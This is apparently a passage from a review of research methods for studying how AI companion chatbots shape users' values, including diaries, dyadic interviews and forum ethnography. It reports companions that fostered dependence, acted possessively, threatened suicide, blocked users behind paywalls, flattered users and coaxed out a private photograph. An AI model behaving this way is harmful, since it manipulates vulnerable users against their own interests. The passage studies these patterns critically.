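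In the group called "fostering co-dependency", the chatbots expressed needs, promised to always be there and kept the conversation going. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, and it asked a string of new questions about how he was feeling.

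In the last group, companions violated the user's boundaries by being possessive, sending unwanted sexual content and provoking arguments. One companion told a woman to change her dress before a party, and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another would angrily block its user during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker group these behaviours under a new term, relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships so that users act in the company's interests instead of their own. The idea extends older work on deceptive or "dark" patterns, such as a pop-up that implies the user is letting someone down by declining an offer. It also covers companion chatbots that openly beg the user to stay, which definitions based on hidden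 influence handle badly. To apply the term, a researcher has to show that the chatbot appealed to the relationship, that the user acted on the appeal, and that the action served the company's interests against the user's. A chat excerpt can establish the appeal and sometimes the response, but deciding whether the action went against the user's interests requires a judgement about the user's life.

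Verbatim text makes participants' accounts much stronger evidence. If the tired student had said only that his companion was insecure, we wouldn't know whether he had given it any reason to be. The quoted exchange shows that he had complained about studying and that the chatbot brought up being abandoned.

However, the paper does not mark which quoted lines come from screenshots and which from interviews. Three participants shared no excerpts, so the lines quoted from them rest on their recall. One of the three is the woman whose companion complained that she was with "a person and not me". The woman who reported the suicide threat did share excerpts, but it is unclear whether they included the threat.

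Screenshots also leave out how the conversation was set up. The possessive companion was a character that another user had created, based on a figure with a mental illness in a book she didn't know. Its behaviour may come more from that description than from anything the company intended. Chats alone cannot establish what a company designed, so they cannot confirm Chen and Hiniker's claim that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users". The paywall during arguments comes closest to doing so, because it shows how the company could profit from arguments, but it doesn't show that the company set out to cause them.

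### Pressure on users and change in users

A companion paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), covers the effects on users. The two papers report the same age, platform, relationship length and diary choice for each of the 16 participants, and the same average interview length, so the participants are the same people. A finding that appears in both papers therefore comes from one study.

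Participants often said the relationship had raised their expectations of human partners. A woman whose ex-boyfriend never listened decided she wanted someone who would. A man who used Grok began comparing people with "a perfect system" and found this made their bad qualities stand out. Another man wanted a partner who could comfort him and was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Chen and Hiniker treat all these effects as participants' perceptions and say readers should not interpret them as causal.

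The two papers together make it possible to compare what a chatbot did with what its user says has changed.

| Participant | Pressure from the chatbot | Change the participant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 21 | insulted her, objected to her dress, threatened suicide | knows better what to look for in a partner, and will avoid possessive ones |
| Man, 24 | worried that he would stop talking to it | expects to be a better boyfriend; has ended the relationship |
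| Woman, 23 | said her parents might not understand her; blocked her during arguments | less interested in talking to her boyfriend |
| Woman, 20 | demanded constant reassurance; accused her of being unfaithful | learned what love is; could now accept a marriage without it |

Strong pressure did not reliably change people in the direction it pushed them. The 21-year-old learned something from her companion's possessiveness that a good friend might have taught her. The 24-year-old left despite the pleas. The 23-year-old did change in the direction of the pressure, but without dates we can't tell whether she had lost interest in her boyfriend before the companion began to take up her attention.

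The 20-year-old comes closest to describing a change in values. She said that because she had already had an ideal relationship with her companion, she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, as long as it did not harm her. If she previously thought love was essential to marriage, this is a large change. But she also told the researchers that she had discovered her father's infidelity the previous summer and had fought with him about it, which could also have lowered her expectations of marriage. Nobody had asked for her views on marriage beforehand.

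The reasons for staying are just as mixed. Seven participants broke up with their companions, and five of them went back. In one of the papers, a 20-year-old man explains his return to the companion app Kindroid by describing animated companions that wave and move their mouths when they talk. In the other, he says he was lonely without a boyfriend. Both explanations may be true, but someone who read only one of the papers would put too much weight on either the app's design or his loneliness.

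### Diaries kept at the time

Diary entries written during the relationship could supply some of the missing dates. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025), students in New Zealand used two mental health apps, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each in random order. They took screenshots of emotionally significant moments, added notes, and discussed them with an interviewer every week. The analysis included 26 of the 34 students who enrolled. These 26 produced more than 1,500 images and 110 hours of recordings, and 18 of them reported at least a light bond with one of the apps.

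The weekly record preserved feelings that a final interview could easily have missed. One student sent a screenshot of a moment when they felt connected to Wysa because it let them take charge of the conversation. By the fourth week they felt no bond with it, because its replies seemed scripted and too focused on promoting services. If interviewed only then, they might have said they had never felt connected to it.

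Xu's study provides little evidence about values, though. It examined bonds, and although participants described their feelings shifting from week to week, the analysis did not track change over time. The app versions also date from 2022 and 2023, when both apps relied mainly on pre-written paths. Woebot usually made users choose from fixed replies, so it had far less room to influence them than a chatbot that can argue for anything.

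Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, come closer to studying personal change. They followed 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress for six weeks. After an initial interview, participants had two sessions a week for four weeks with Ernie Bot, Baidu's language model, and filled in a diary after the sessions. They then had a week off and a final interview. The researchers also kept the full text of all 128 sessions, so they did not depend on participants to choose excerpts.

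People increasingly talked like the chatbot. The share of their words that overlapped with its language rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth, and references to its earlier statements rose from an average of 1.2 to 3.3. Scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4. In their diaries, participants first expressed doubts about the chatbot's insights and later wrote about feeling more hopeful. One participant began to keep a journal outside the sessions about career paths they had never considered.

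Fan and Liu's study provides good evidence that people picked up the chatbot's language, and some evidence that they told their own stories differently. It doesn't show that their values changed. Someone who learns to call a conflict at work a chance to practise assertiveness may still want what they wanted before. People also tend to pick up words from whoever they are talking to. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had set up the chatbot to encourage reflection, so a human listener with the same instructions might have had a similar effect. Fan and Liu also give two dates for the second questionnaire, week 4 and week 6, so it is unclear whether the higher scores lasted after the sessions ended.

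### How the diary affects the result

Researchers asked participants in the romance and Woebot studies to choose and share important or emotional moments. This is a sensible way to find examples of pressure, but not to measure how common it is. Ten screenshots of a chatbot pleading with its user could come from a week of chats or from two years of them, so researchers need complete chat histories to work out the rate.

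Rereading old chats can also expose people to the pressure again. One woman had nearly changed her mind about deleting Replika when her companion said goodbye. Years later she logged back in to reread her chats for Chen and Hiniker's study, and the companion told her it had missed her. Researchers who ask former users to reread old conversations should let them work from an exported copy so they don't have to reopen the app.

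Keeping a diary may itself change people. Most participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues began with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations, often without noticing. One, who noticed only when a conversation upset her, said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening." Regular diary questions about why she had used the chatbot might have made her realise much earlier, and perhaps stop. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that their diary may have drawn attention to habits that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

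The diary could also produce the benefits that researchers credit to the chatbot. One of Fan and Liu's participants wrote that "just typing about my worries" each week had forced them to organise their thoughts. The participant meant typing to the chatbot, but was also typing in the diary. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to use only the chatbot, keep only the diary, or do both.

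Diary entries written soon after an event can reveal steps that people would probably forget. A participant in the study by Volpato and colleagues wrote that the AI's responses left them feeling "unseen", and that they might drop the instructions they had given it. By the next entry they had changed the instructions and felt "more seen". The two entries show a user adjusting a chatbot until it gave the validation they wanted. In an interview a year later, the same person might remember only that the AI understood them.

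Four weeks is enough to document moments like this, but probably not a lasting change in what someone cares about. In Xu's study, some students' early curiosity faded as conversations became repetitive, so a real effect in the second week may be gone by the tenth. A short diary is more useful for studying values if the researcher treats it as a baseline and asks the same questions again months later.

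### A prompt for value change

An event-triggered prompt for a study of Ines might read:

> On any day when you say yes or no to something that matters to you, please write a few lines before bed. What were the options, and why did you choose the one you did? What did you give up for it? Who or what did you turn to while deciding, if anyone or anything?

Because a decision triggers each entry, Ines also writes about choices she made without the chatbot, and the researcher can compare these with the choices she made with it. If a chat triggered each entry instead, every entry would involve the AI, which would then look important whatever its real influence. A trigger such as "when you notice that your priorities have changed" would be worse, since it would miss any change she did not notice and would encourage her to look for changes.

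The question about what she gave up matters because values show most clearly when they conflict. Almost everyone cares about both family and freedom, but a choice between them shows which mattered more that day. The prompt avoids the words "value", "change" and "influence" and does not mention AI. She can answer the last question with a chatbot, her sister, a colleague or nobody.

In a diary study, the researcher would ask for the participant's related chats only at the end. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers waited until the final interview to ask for consent to collect conversations, because people may write differently if they know someone will read their chats. A short weekly form asking whether the participant had made any important decisions would show whether a gap in the diary was a week without such decisions or a skipped entry.

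Suppose in March she turns down an extra shift to have lunch with her parents, and in October she skips their anniversary for a job interview. Two entries prove little, so the researcher would look for the same trade-off in entries about money and church, then check whether the chatbot encouraged those choices before or after she began to make them. In answering the last question, she would also name the people who watched her decide, some of whom may remember the decisions differently.

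## Interviews that include a second party

Ines can tell an interviewer what her sister thinks of the chatbot, but her sister may have noticed things Ines has not, such as the month when Ines stopped phoning. In a dyadic interview, the researcher questions two related parties, together or separately, and compares their accounts. In *Collecting Data Through Dyadic Interviews*, Morgan (2024) found 471 journal articles that used the method. Researchers interviewed the pair together in 55% of them, separately in 38%, and both ways in 7%. Most of the pairs were couples or other relatives.

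In research on AI, the second party can be someone close to the user, such as a relative, who sees the user's life from outside the conversation. It can also be the chatbot itself, which has only the information supplied by the user and the software.

### Together or separately

The best guidance comes from research on illness and work. In *Conducting dyadic, relational research about endometriosis*, Hudson, Law and colleagues (2018) separately interviewed both partners in 22 couples living with endometriosis, a painful condition in which the lining of the womb grows outside it. For 17 couples, two interviewers worked at the same time, so the partners could not confer between interviews and neither interviewer could reveal what the other partner had said. One woman said she hid from her partner how much sex hurt, and one man said he kept quiet about his fear of not having children to spare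 his partner's feelings. They would probably not have said so with their partners listening.

Joint sessions, by contrast, let people who know each other challenge each other's claims. *The Practice of Dyadic Interviewing* (Szulc and King, 2022) describes 47 joint interviews about altruism at work. In one, a support worker called Andy denied that his helpfulness was altruistic. His colleague Gail reminded him of research he had done to help a man called Ian, and of a birthday card he had organised. Andy softened his position, though he never accepted the label. An interviewer who had just met him would not have known those examples. In another session, though, one man talked so much that his colleague barely spoke until the interviewer turned to her.

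If Ines said that family mattered to her as much as ever, her sister might bring up the lunches Ines had missed. Ines might then remember something she had left out, or agree to keep the peace. It makes sense to interview the sisters separately first, and then together only if both want that.

### Comparing the two accounts

Hudson and colleagues designed some questions to compare partners' answers. They asked each partner to name the biggest issue for themselves and the biggest issue for the other, which showed how well each understood the other. A researcher could similarly ask both Ines and her sister what mattered most to Ines in January and what matters most to her now.

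The team then labelled passages as overlaps, where partners agreed, contrasts, where they disagreed, and omissions, where only one of them raised a subject. Applied to the sisters, the labels might look like this:

| Subject | Ines | Her sister | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | told the family after she had refused it | heard about it afterwards | overlap |
| Sunday lunch | it always felt like a duty | Ines used to organise it | contrast |
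| Friend abroad | sent photographs all year | does not mention the friend | omission |
| Phone calls | does not mention them | they stopped in March | omission |

Researchers who assume that both accounts describe one set of facts try to resolve disagreements between them, while those who assume that each person constructs their own version of events treat the disagreements as findings. *Qualitative dyadic analysis in care partnership research* (Parks, Gotlib Conn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 112 studies of patients and their caregivers and found that only 12% of the primary studies clearly stated such assumptions. Researchers also treated omissions inconsistently, with one team counting them as disagreements and another excluding them from the analysis.

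A study of changing values needs both approaches. The date of the last phone call has one right answer, which a phone bill could confirm. The sisters' differing accounts of Sunday lunch are harder to resolve. Ines may have hidden her feelings for years, or she may have enjoyed the lunches in January and now remember them in light of her December priorities. An interview with Ines alone could not reveal the second possibility, because she would sincerely believe her own account. Accounts that agree also need checking, since sisters talk to each other and may have settled on a shared story.

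### What relatives can see

No published study appears to have interviewed chatbot users and their relatives in matched pairs about how the users have changed. Researchers have mostly relied on users' accounts of their relatives. Pang and colleagues, for example, asked people with AI partners whether anyone in their lives had noticed changes in their behaviour or availability.

*Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024) comes closer, with interviews of both teenagers and parents. But the interviewers asked parents how well they understood the tools, what controls they used and what conflicts those controls had caused, not whether their child's priorities had changed. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports interviews with 24 parents about mock-ups of conversations between children and ChatGPT.

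Two other studies compare young people's views with parents' views. Both help to show what a relative could contribute, although neither used dyadic interviews. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,489 Reddit posts from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents, all about young people's use of AI companions. The posters were not matched by family. A language model labelled the posts using a codebook that the team had tested by hand.

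| What the post discusses | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents report what they can notice. A parent can see that a child is awake at 2 a.m. without reading any messages, and explicit messages stand out to a parent who does read them. A chat about a quarrel with a friend goes unnoticed whether or not the parent reads the messages.

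This is plausible, but the forums may explain part of the gap. Parents tend to post after an alarming discovery, and some were writing about young children. The model and the human coders also agreed only moderately when labeling emotional support as a benefit (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although such errors are unlikely to account for a difference as large as 27% versus 5%.

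If the explanation is right, relatives should be able to report reliably on changes in how someone sleeps, how they spend their time and whom they see, but much less reliably on the conversations that might change what that person cares about. Relatives can still raise the right question, as when one parent worried that their daughter, who was still learning what a relationship is, was learning it all from a bot.

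In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15, but surveyed them online rather than interviewing them. Each person read two short conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it pointed out that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. Excluding people who wanted neither or were unsure, 66.8% of the adolescents chose the relational style and 13.8% chose the transparent one, compared with 53.4% and 28.8% of the parents.

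Kim and colleagues compared these choices between the two groups, not within each family, so readers can tell little from the percentages about how often a parent and child disagreed. In 100 families where 67 children and 53 parents choose the relational style, the number of split families could range from 14, when every parent who chooses it has a child who does too, to 80, when the choices overlap as little as possible. The team could find the real number in its existing data. The paper also describes the parents' question in two ways, as which style they preferred for their child and as which chatbot they would use in their own lives. A parent might answer those differently.

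One of the study's analyses does link parents' answers to their own child's. Parents rated their child's family relationships, and the average rating was lower for children who chose the relational style than for those who chose the transparent one (46.6 versus 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical). However, parents were rating relationships that they are part of, and the study cannot show whether family difficulties led to the preference.

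### Bias, secrets and conflict at home

Relatives have their own interests, which can bias their accounts. When the parents in Berkane and colleagues' study wrote about AI replacing human contact, they mostly described children confiding less in them, while teenagers also mentioned friends and romantic partners. Ines's sister has lost Ines's company on Sundays and may blame the chatbot because it is the newest thing in Ines's life. Relatives can also be biased in a chatbot's favour. One man told Chen and Hiniker that when he has an autistic meltdown, his family tell him to use Kindroid, and that it makes him feel better. A family that relies on an app in this way has a reason to think well of it. An interviewer can reduce both biases by asking relatives what they saw, and when, before mentioning AI.

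Some relatives don't know about the user's AI relationship. Five of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* had human partners, and one of them had not told their spouse about the AI relationship. A 32-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he would not be comfortable with his family and friends knowing about his Replika. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community and found that 4.1% described an AI relationship that a human partner knew about and 0.7% described a secret one. The true share of secret relationships may be higher, because people have reason not to post about a secret. A study that requires both partners to take part will miss these users, and a researcher who contacted a spouse directly could expose them. The user therefore has to choose which relative to involve and contact them first, which favours families on good terms.

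Publishing the results also risks jigsaw identification, in which participants who recognise their own words can often work out which quotations came from their partner. Hudson and colleagues labelled quotations only "female participant" or "male participant", and seldom presented two partners' accounts side by side. They had good reason to be careful, since one person had spoken several times about ending the relationship. But these precautions make it harder for readers to check the comparisons on which the method depends.

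Researchers can't guarantee confidentiality in a joint session, as Szulc and King told their participants. One manager wrote afterwards that she had not realised how much her colleague did for personal gain. Family members, unlike colleagues, usually have to keep living together after such a discovery. Parents in Berkane and colleagues' study often blocked or deleted an app once they found it, so a teenager who spoke openly in front of a parent could lose an app they relied on. Before interviewing a teenager, the researcher should tell both the teenager and the parent what the researcher would have to pass on, such as a risk of suicide. A parent can also hand over a child's chat logs without the child's agreement.

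### When the chatbot joins the interview

Few interviews with a chatbot present have been published, and those are mostly journalistic. The Star's *Admit it, you’re in a relationship with AI* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg Opinion column by Parmy Olson, describes one that Amelia Miller conducted in early 2025 for a project with the Oxford Internet Institute. Miller interviewed a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for over a year and a half. The woman shared her screen over Zoom, and Miller asked her and the chatbot whether they ever fought. The woman was sometimes frustrated by ChatGPT's limited memory and generic remarks, but felt she had come too far to "delete him". The column does not quote ChatGPT's answer.

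BBC Science Focus's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* prints longer replies. Vera, a married woman of 44, pasted a journalist's questions into a chat with "Teddy", her customised version of Claude. According to Teddy's replies, Vera had once believed she was "just a waste of space" and had become gentler with herself during their seven months together.

Teddy's description of Vera's earlier self probably came from Vera, because Teddy has no continuous memory between conversations and she uploads summaries of the relationship each time they talk. Although the replies read like a witness's account of how she changed, they probably can't provide independent confirmation of her own account.

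Users can also shape the tone. Rob, whose AI partner "Lani" also answered questions for the article, had previously changed Lani's instructions to make it less flattering. Even so, the psychologist Thao Ha found both chatbots' answers entirely appreciative of their users, and the computational social scientist Ryan Boyd analyzed the text and found persuasive language arguing for the relationships. Gail was useful in the altruism study because she contradicted Andy from her own knowledge of him. A chatbot inclined to please its user is unlikely to contradict them, and its only information about Sunday lunch is what Ines has typed.

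The answers are still evidence of how the chatbot behaves in that relationship. An interviewer could have Ines ask it what she should do if a friend suggested using it less, and see whether the reply encouraged her to listen to the friend. Repeating the question in fresh sessions, with and without her saved history, would help show how much the answer depended on that history. Ines's reaction is also worth recording, because if she revised her own story after reading the chatbot's version, the interviewer would have seen the chatbot influence her.

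The session may affect the relationship too, because the questions can stay in the chat history and influence later replies. The questions also pass through a company's servers. INGENIO, a Spanish research institute, describes a study by Rongjun Ma and colleagues in which one AI partner promised confidentiality to encourage its user to share a photograph, although the platforms can store what users send and may share it with others.

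Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people in romantic relationships with AI, some of whom asked their AI partner's permission before taking part or sharing private conversations. Like the women in Feng and colleagues' study who acted on their companions' wishes, these participants treated the chatbot as having a say. That is informative about the users, but it also means a companion could keep its user out of the study by discouraging them from talking to researchers. Researchers investigating manipulation would particularly want to interview such users.

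## Observation of user communities and researchers' own use

Some people who would turn down an interview still write about their AI companions in online groups, where other users reply. A researcher can read these exchanges without asking anyone a question, so nobody is trying to please an interviewer. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, points out that each community's norms still shape what people post, so an ethnographer studies those norms as well as the posts.

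### What makes a study ethnographic

Ethnography requires a long stay with a group, usually months, during which the researcher learns its vocabulary and what gets a newcomer told off. When the group meets online, researchers call this digital ethnography. ETHOS, a research lab at the IT University of Copenhagen that studies Replika forums, describes its aim as writing from the users' point of view. Ethnographers also keep field notes, dated descriptions of what happened and what they made of it at the time. The notes preserve early impressions that the researcher might otherwise revise later.

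Suppose a newcomer to a forum for companion chatbot users writes that her chatbot forgot her birthday. A researcher coding the posts might label this "memory failure". An ethnographer who had spent a year in the forum might also notice that regulars now tell her to be patient with the companion, whereas last spring they would have told her to edit its settings. The ethnographer might also notice that nobody answers the one member who calls it a software fault.

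Researchers' backgrounds affect what people show them and what they notice. Outsiders can miss what an in-joke means, for example, and insiders can overlook a habit that would have alarmed them when they joined. Ethnographers therefore describe their own position in relation to the community they study. In *Punchlines Unbound* (2026), a study of comedy in virtual reality, the first author had never used social VR before, spent nine months with a comedy community and ended up performing on stage. One co-author who was new to VR questioned what the others took for granted, and another with long experience of the platform judged whether the interpretations were plausible. In research on AI companions, Pang and colleagues describe themselves as part of the artificial intimacy community, whereas *Large Language Lovers* is by researchers who have no AI companion relationships.

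Many researchers study online communities without extended fieldwork, by downloading posts, labeling them and looking for patterns. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* (Huang, Zou and Huang) analyzes 2,485 posts by women in a "Human-Machine Love" group on Douban, a Chinese forum site. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analyzes 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romance with an AI. Such studies cover more people and years than one observer could, but the choice of posts limits the questions they can answer. As *Me and My Bot* notes, a collection of only romantic disclosures can't show how much of a community's talk is about members' own relationships.

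### What members teach one another

One of the fullest recent ethnographies of AI companion users comes from China. For *The Paradox of AI Intimacy* (2026), Zhang spent twelve months studying "Dreaming Girls", young women who have romances with characters from anime, manga and games, now through apps such as LoveyDovey, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Zhang combined interviews and participant observation with analysis of posts on rednote and Weibo. Many of the women share the character models they have customised, so that others can begin a relationship with a character without customising it themselves. They also post about moments that delighted or disappointed them, and Zhang argues that some of the emotion they first directed at the character goes into relationships within the group.

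This complicates the common worry that AI companions isolate people. It would also be hard to see in one user's chats, which might show a boyfriend's detailed personality but not that another fan wrote it. The group also makes it harder to attribute a change to the AI. If a Dreaming Girl comes to care less about marriage, the chatbot may have contributed, but so may a year among friends who treat her choice as normal. If Ines had joined a forum in April, a researcher would have to consider its influence on her as well.

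For *AI "Zaizai" and "Character-Customizing" Practices*, Pan and Mou (2026) spent a year studying users of Chinese companion chatbots. These users share a view of the chatbot as an "AI baby" and call creating and correcting it "kneading a person", after the goddess Nüwa, who made humans from yellow clay. Researchers call such home-made explanations of a technology folk theories. Users who hold this one have a reason to be patient, since they can see a bad reply as something the baby has yet to learn. Pan and Mou argue that companies exploit this effort to train their models, keep their users and hide flaws in their products. In *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm*, Pan, Fortunati and Edwards had earlier found that members of an early Replika community put a lot of thought and feeling into training their chatbots.

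In most chatbots, the underlying model doesn't change while someone talks to it. The software feeds it earlier messages and saved notes, and the company may or may not use the chats to train a later version. The folk theory that users train a chatbot by talking to it is therefore at best partly right, though Pan and Mou also describe every conversation as training for the agent. Users still put effort into these conversations, and they may continue partly because they believe they are raising someone.

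The posts that members upvote show which attachments they approve of. *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed the top posts in a subreddit (a forum on Reddit) with more than 27,000 members. Pictures of users with their AI companions were a main subject of the most viewed posts. Some members had wedding rings to mark the relationship, and members reassured one another and defended such relationships against stigma. Top posts are poor evidence of what most members experience, however, because users who lose interest in a companion have little to post about and might get few votes.

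An ethnographer can also follow one member closely. Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, recruited "Andrea", a middle-aged autistic businesswoman, from the Replika subreddit in May 2025. They corresponded by email and direct message until October, and Hollis kept checking that she still consented. Andrea had lost Xander, her Replika companion of six months, when a software update corrupted the chatbot. Months of correspondence give a participant time to reconsider earlier answers, which a single interview rarely allows. However, the researcher has little means of checking the participant's story, and Andrea cannot represent the rest of the subreddit.

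### What teenagers post about companions

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI companions, probably written by teenagers. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to help reduce a huge collection of posts to a set small enough for two people to interpret.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect public posts from 260 subreddits | 895,600 posts |
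| Score keywords, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress | 9,884 posts |
| Have the model judge whether the writer was probably aged 13 to 17 | 6,511 posts |
| Remove duplicates, deleted text and the shortest posts | 5,608 posts |
| Have the model pick out quotations, and keep those that match the post exactly | 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts |
| Group similar quotations by software | 10,618 quotations in 62 topics |
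| Review the topics by hand | 53 topics in seven themes |

A few of the accounts describe something close to a change in values. One writer said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another noticed their personality outside the app moving towards the persona they played in it. A third had come to resemble their characters more than they were comfortable with. Other writers were glad of the effect. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised their assigned gender did not fit, and another practised romantic conversation and then told a crush how they felt. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

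The largest theme, the moral, social and academic harms of dependence, appears in 1,730 of the 3,930 posts (44%). Namvarpour and colleagues warn against reading such figures as estimates of how common an experience is. The keyword search favoured attachment and distress. The model treated mentions of school, exams and parents as signs of a teenage writer, and it was instructed to prioritise quotations about dependence and problems at school. A post about enjoying roleplay over the summer could have been excluded at any of these steps.

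In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the writers the model labelled as teenagers were teenagers, but it missed 26% of the teenagers in the test. The grouping software later set aside 38% of the quotations because they fitted no topic. Two researchers interpreted the topics together, so nobody knows how closely they would have agreed working separately.

The collection also can't be used to follow most of its authors over time. Its 3,930 posts come from 3,523 authors, so at least 88% of the authors appear only once. When one of them describes a change, the only evidence of what they were like before is their own memory. An ethnographer who stayed in one of these forums for a year could compare a member's posts from spring and autumn.

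Deleted posts leave another gap in the data. Namvarpour and colleagues excluded posts whose text was missing, which respects the wishes of people who deleted their posts. But these people probably differ from those who leave their posts up. They may include teenagers who quit the app and felt embarrassed, or whose parents found the account. Moderators also remove posts that break a community's rules, so the remaining posts can make its members look more united than they are.

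The users who wrote the surviving posts did not expect researchers to study them. Institutional reviewers decided that the project was not human-subjects research, because the posts were public and the team had no contact with users. Namvarpour and colleagues still left out usernames and links and paraphrased the accounts they printed, since anyone could find a post by searching for an exact phrase. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users who lost companions during a change in national regulation, also paraphrases its rednote posts instead of quoting them. The first author translated the paraphrases into English, and another Chinese speaker checked them against the originals.

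Paraphrasing users' posts helps protect their privacy, but it removes the original wording, which matters in a study of values. "I don't want to visit my parents" and "I don't have to visit my parents" suggest different changes, and a careless paraphrase could turn one into the other. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes comments from Japanese and English-speaking users who had just lost access to a model. Translation makes the Japanese comments hard to trace but doesn't protect the English ones. A researcher who needs the exact words can ask the person who posted them for permission, although a stranger's message about an intimate post may be unwelcome.

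### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model behind many people's AI companions, from ChatGPT's standard menu. It restored the model for paying users after an outcry, but retired it on 13 February 2026. Users campaigned to save it under the hashtag #keep4o.

For researchers, this was a natural disruption, an event outside their control that changes many people's circumstances at once. If Ines gave up her chatbot herself, it might be because her priorities had already changed. But OpenAI chose the date for its own reasons, so a sudden change in users' behaviour just afterwards is easier to attribute to the loss.

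Companion users had faced similar losses before. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions in five subreddits, and reports that Replika users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later in 2023, users held digital funerals. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology.

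Users described GPT-4o's successors in similar terms, as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". These words imply explanations of a technical change. Calling a companion "lobotomized" suggests that it is still there but the company has injured it, and members who believe this have a reason to campaign for its restoration. "Soulless" suggests something more like an impostor, and members who accept that explanation may feel that the original companion is gone.

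*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the #keep4o movement by theme. Of these, 14.9% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, 9.5% were about what made the model distinctive, and 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. The posts therefore show what users had liked about the model they lost and how much they minded the way OpenAI treated them.

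Much of what people missed was practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts from the backlash to a model's removal and found signs of personal attachment in 402 of them (27%). In 93 posts, people expressed both attachment and practical dependence on the model. Some had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers, and one called its removal without notice a blow to their business. Others wrote as if the company had taken away a trusted colleague.

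*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That interpretation fits poorly with the coded posts, nearly three-quarters of which contained no sign of attachment. People can leave their feelings out of a short post, but someone whose working methods have stopped working has a reasonable complaint. The same paper tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy and concluded that something else had changed. Users may have noticed a real difference but misidentified it. One writer in the teenage collection wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back, and a model could lose all of those without becoming less empathetic.

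None of this shows that GPT-4o gave anyone new values. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes Abbey, a 45-year-old who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion. She says the companion has helped her get over an abusive relationship, and she hopes to be ready for another human partner. Chris Smith, a trucking manager, credits his companion with helping him pay off debt, eat better and treat his girlfriend well. Both would have good reason to miss their chatbots. But people in debt usually already want to pay it off, and Abbey may have wanted a kind partner all along. Grief at losing a product can show that it served something a person valued, but not where that value came from.

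The people who lost GPT-4o in February were also an unusual group. After August, users had to pay for access, so many who did not much mind losing it had probably stopped using it already. People campaigning to save a product also have a reason to describe its loss as strongly as they can.

A stronger study would compare posts by the same people before they used the model, while they used it and long after it disappeared. Suppose a woman says her companion taught her to put herself first. If she still puts herself first a year after losing it, she may have adopted a lasting value. If she returns to her old habits within a month, the behaviour probably depended on the companion.

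### When researchers use the chatbot themselves

AI products can be withdrawn before researchers have recruited anyone to study. Meta released a set of chatbots with distinct personalities in September 2023 and withdrew them about ten months later. *Collaborative Autoethnography as a Method to Explore Short-Lived Social AI Chatbots* (Cho, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) describes how four researchers studied them in ten days by using the chatbots themselves. In autoethnography, researchers analyse their own experience as evidence about a wider culture, and in the collaborative version several researchers do this and compare their results.

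Each researcher first wrote down their past experience with chatbots and what they thought of Meta's. They then spent five days with one chatbot and five with another, in at least two 20-minute sessions a day. That comes to at least 80 sessions and about 27 hours of conversation across the team. After each session they noted what had happened, how they felt, and what they thought of the chatbot and their relationship with it. At least two researchers used each of the four chatbots, and nobody discussed their experiences until the ten days were over.

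The researchers then took turns describing their impressions and put memorable moments on a shared whiteboard. They read one another's notes, and when two people had used the same chatbot, they also read each other's full conversations. Finally, they grouped the material by theme and reviewed it again for positive and negative moments.

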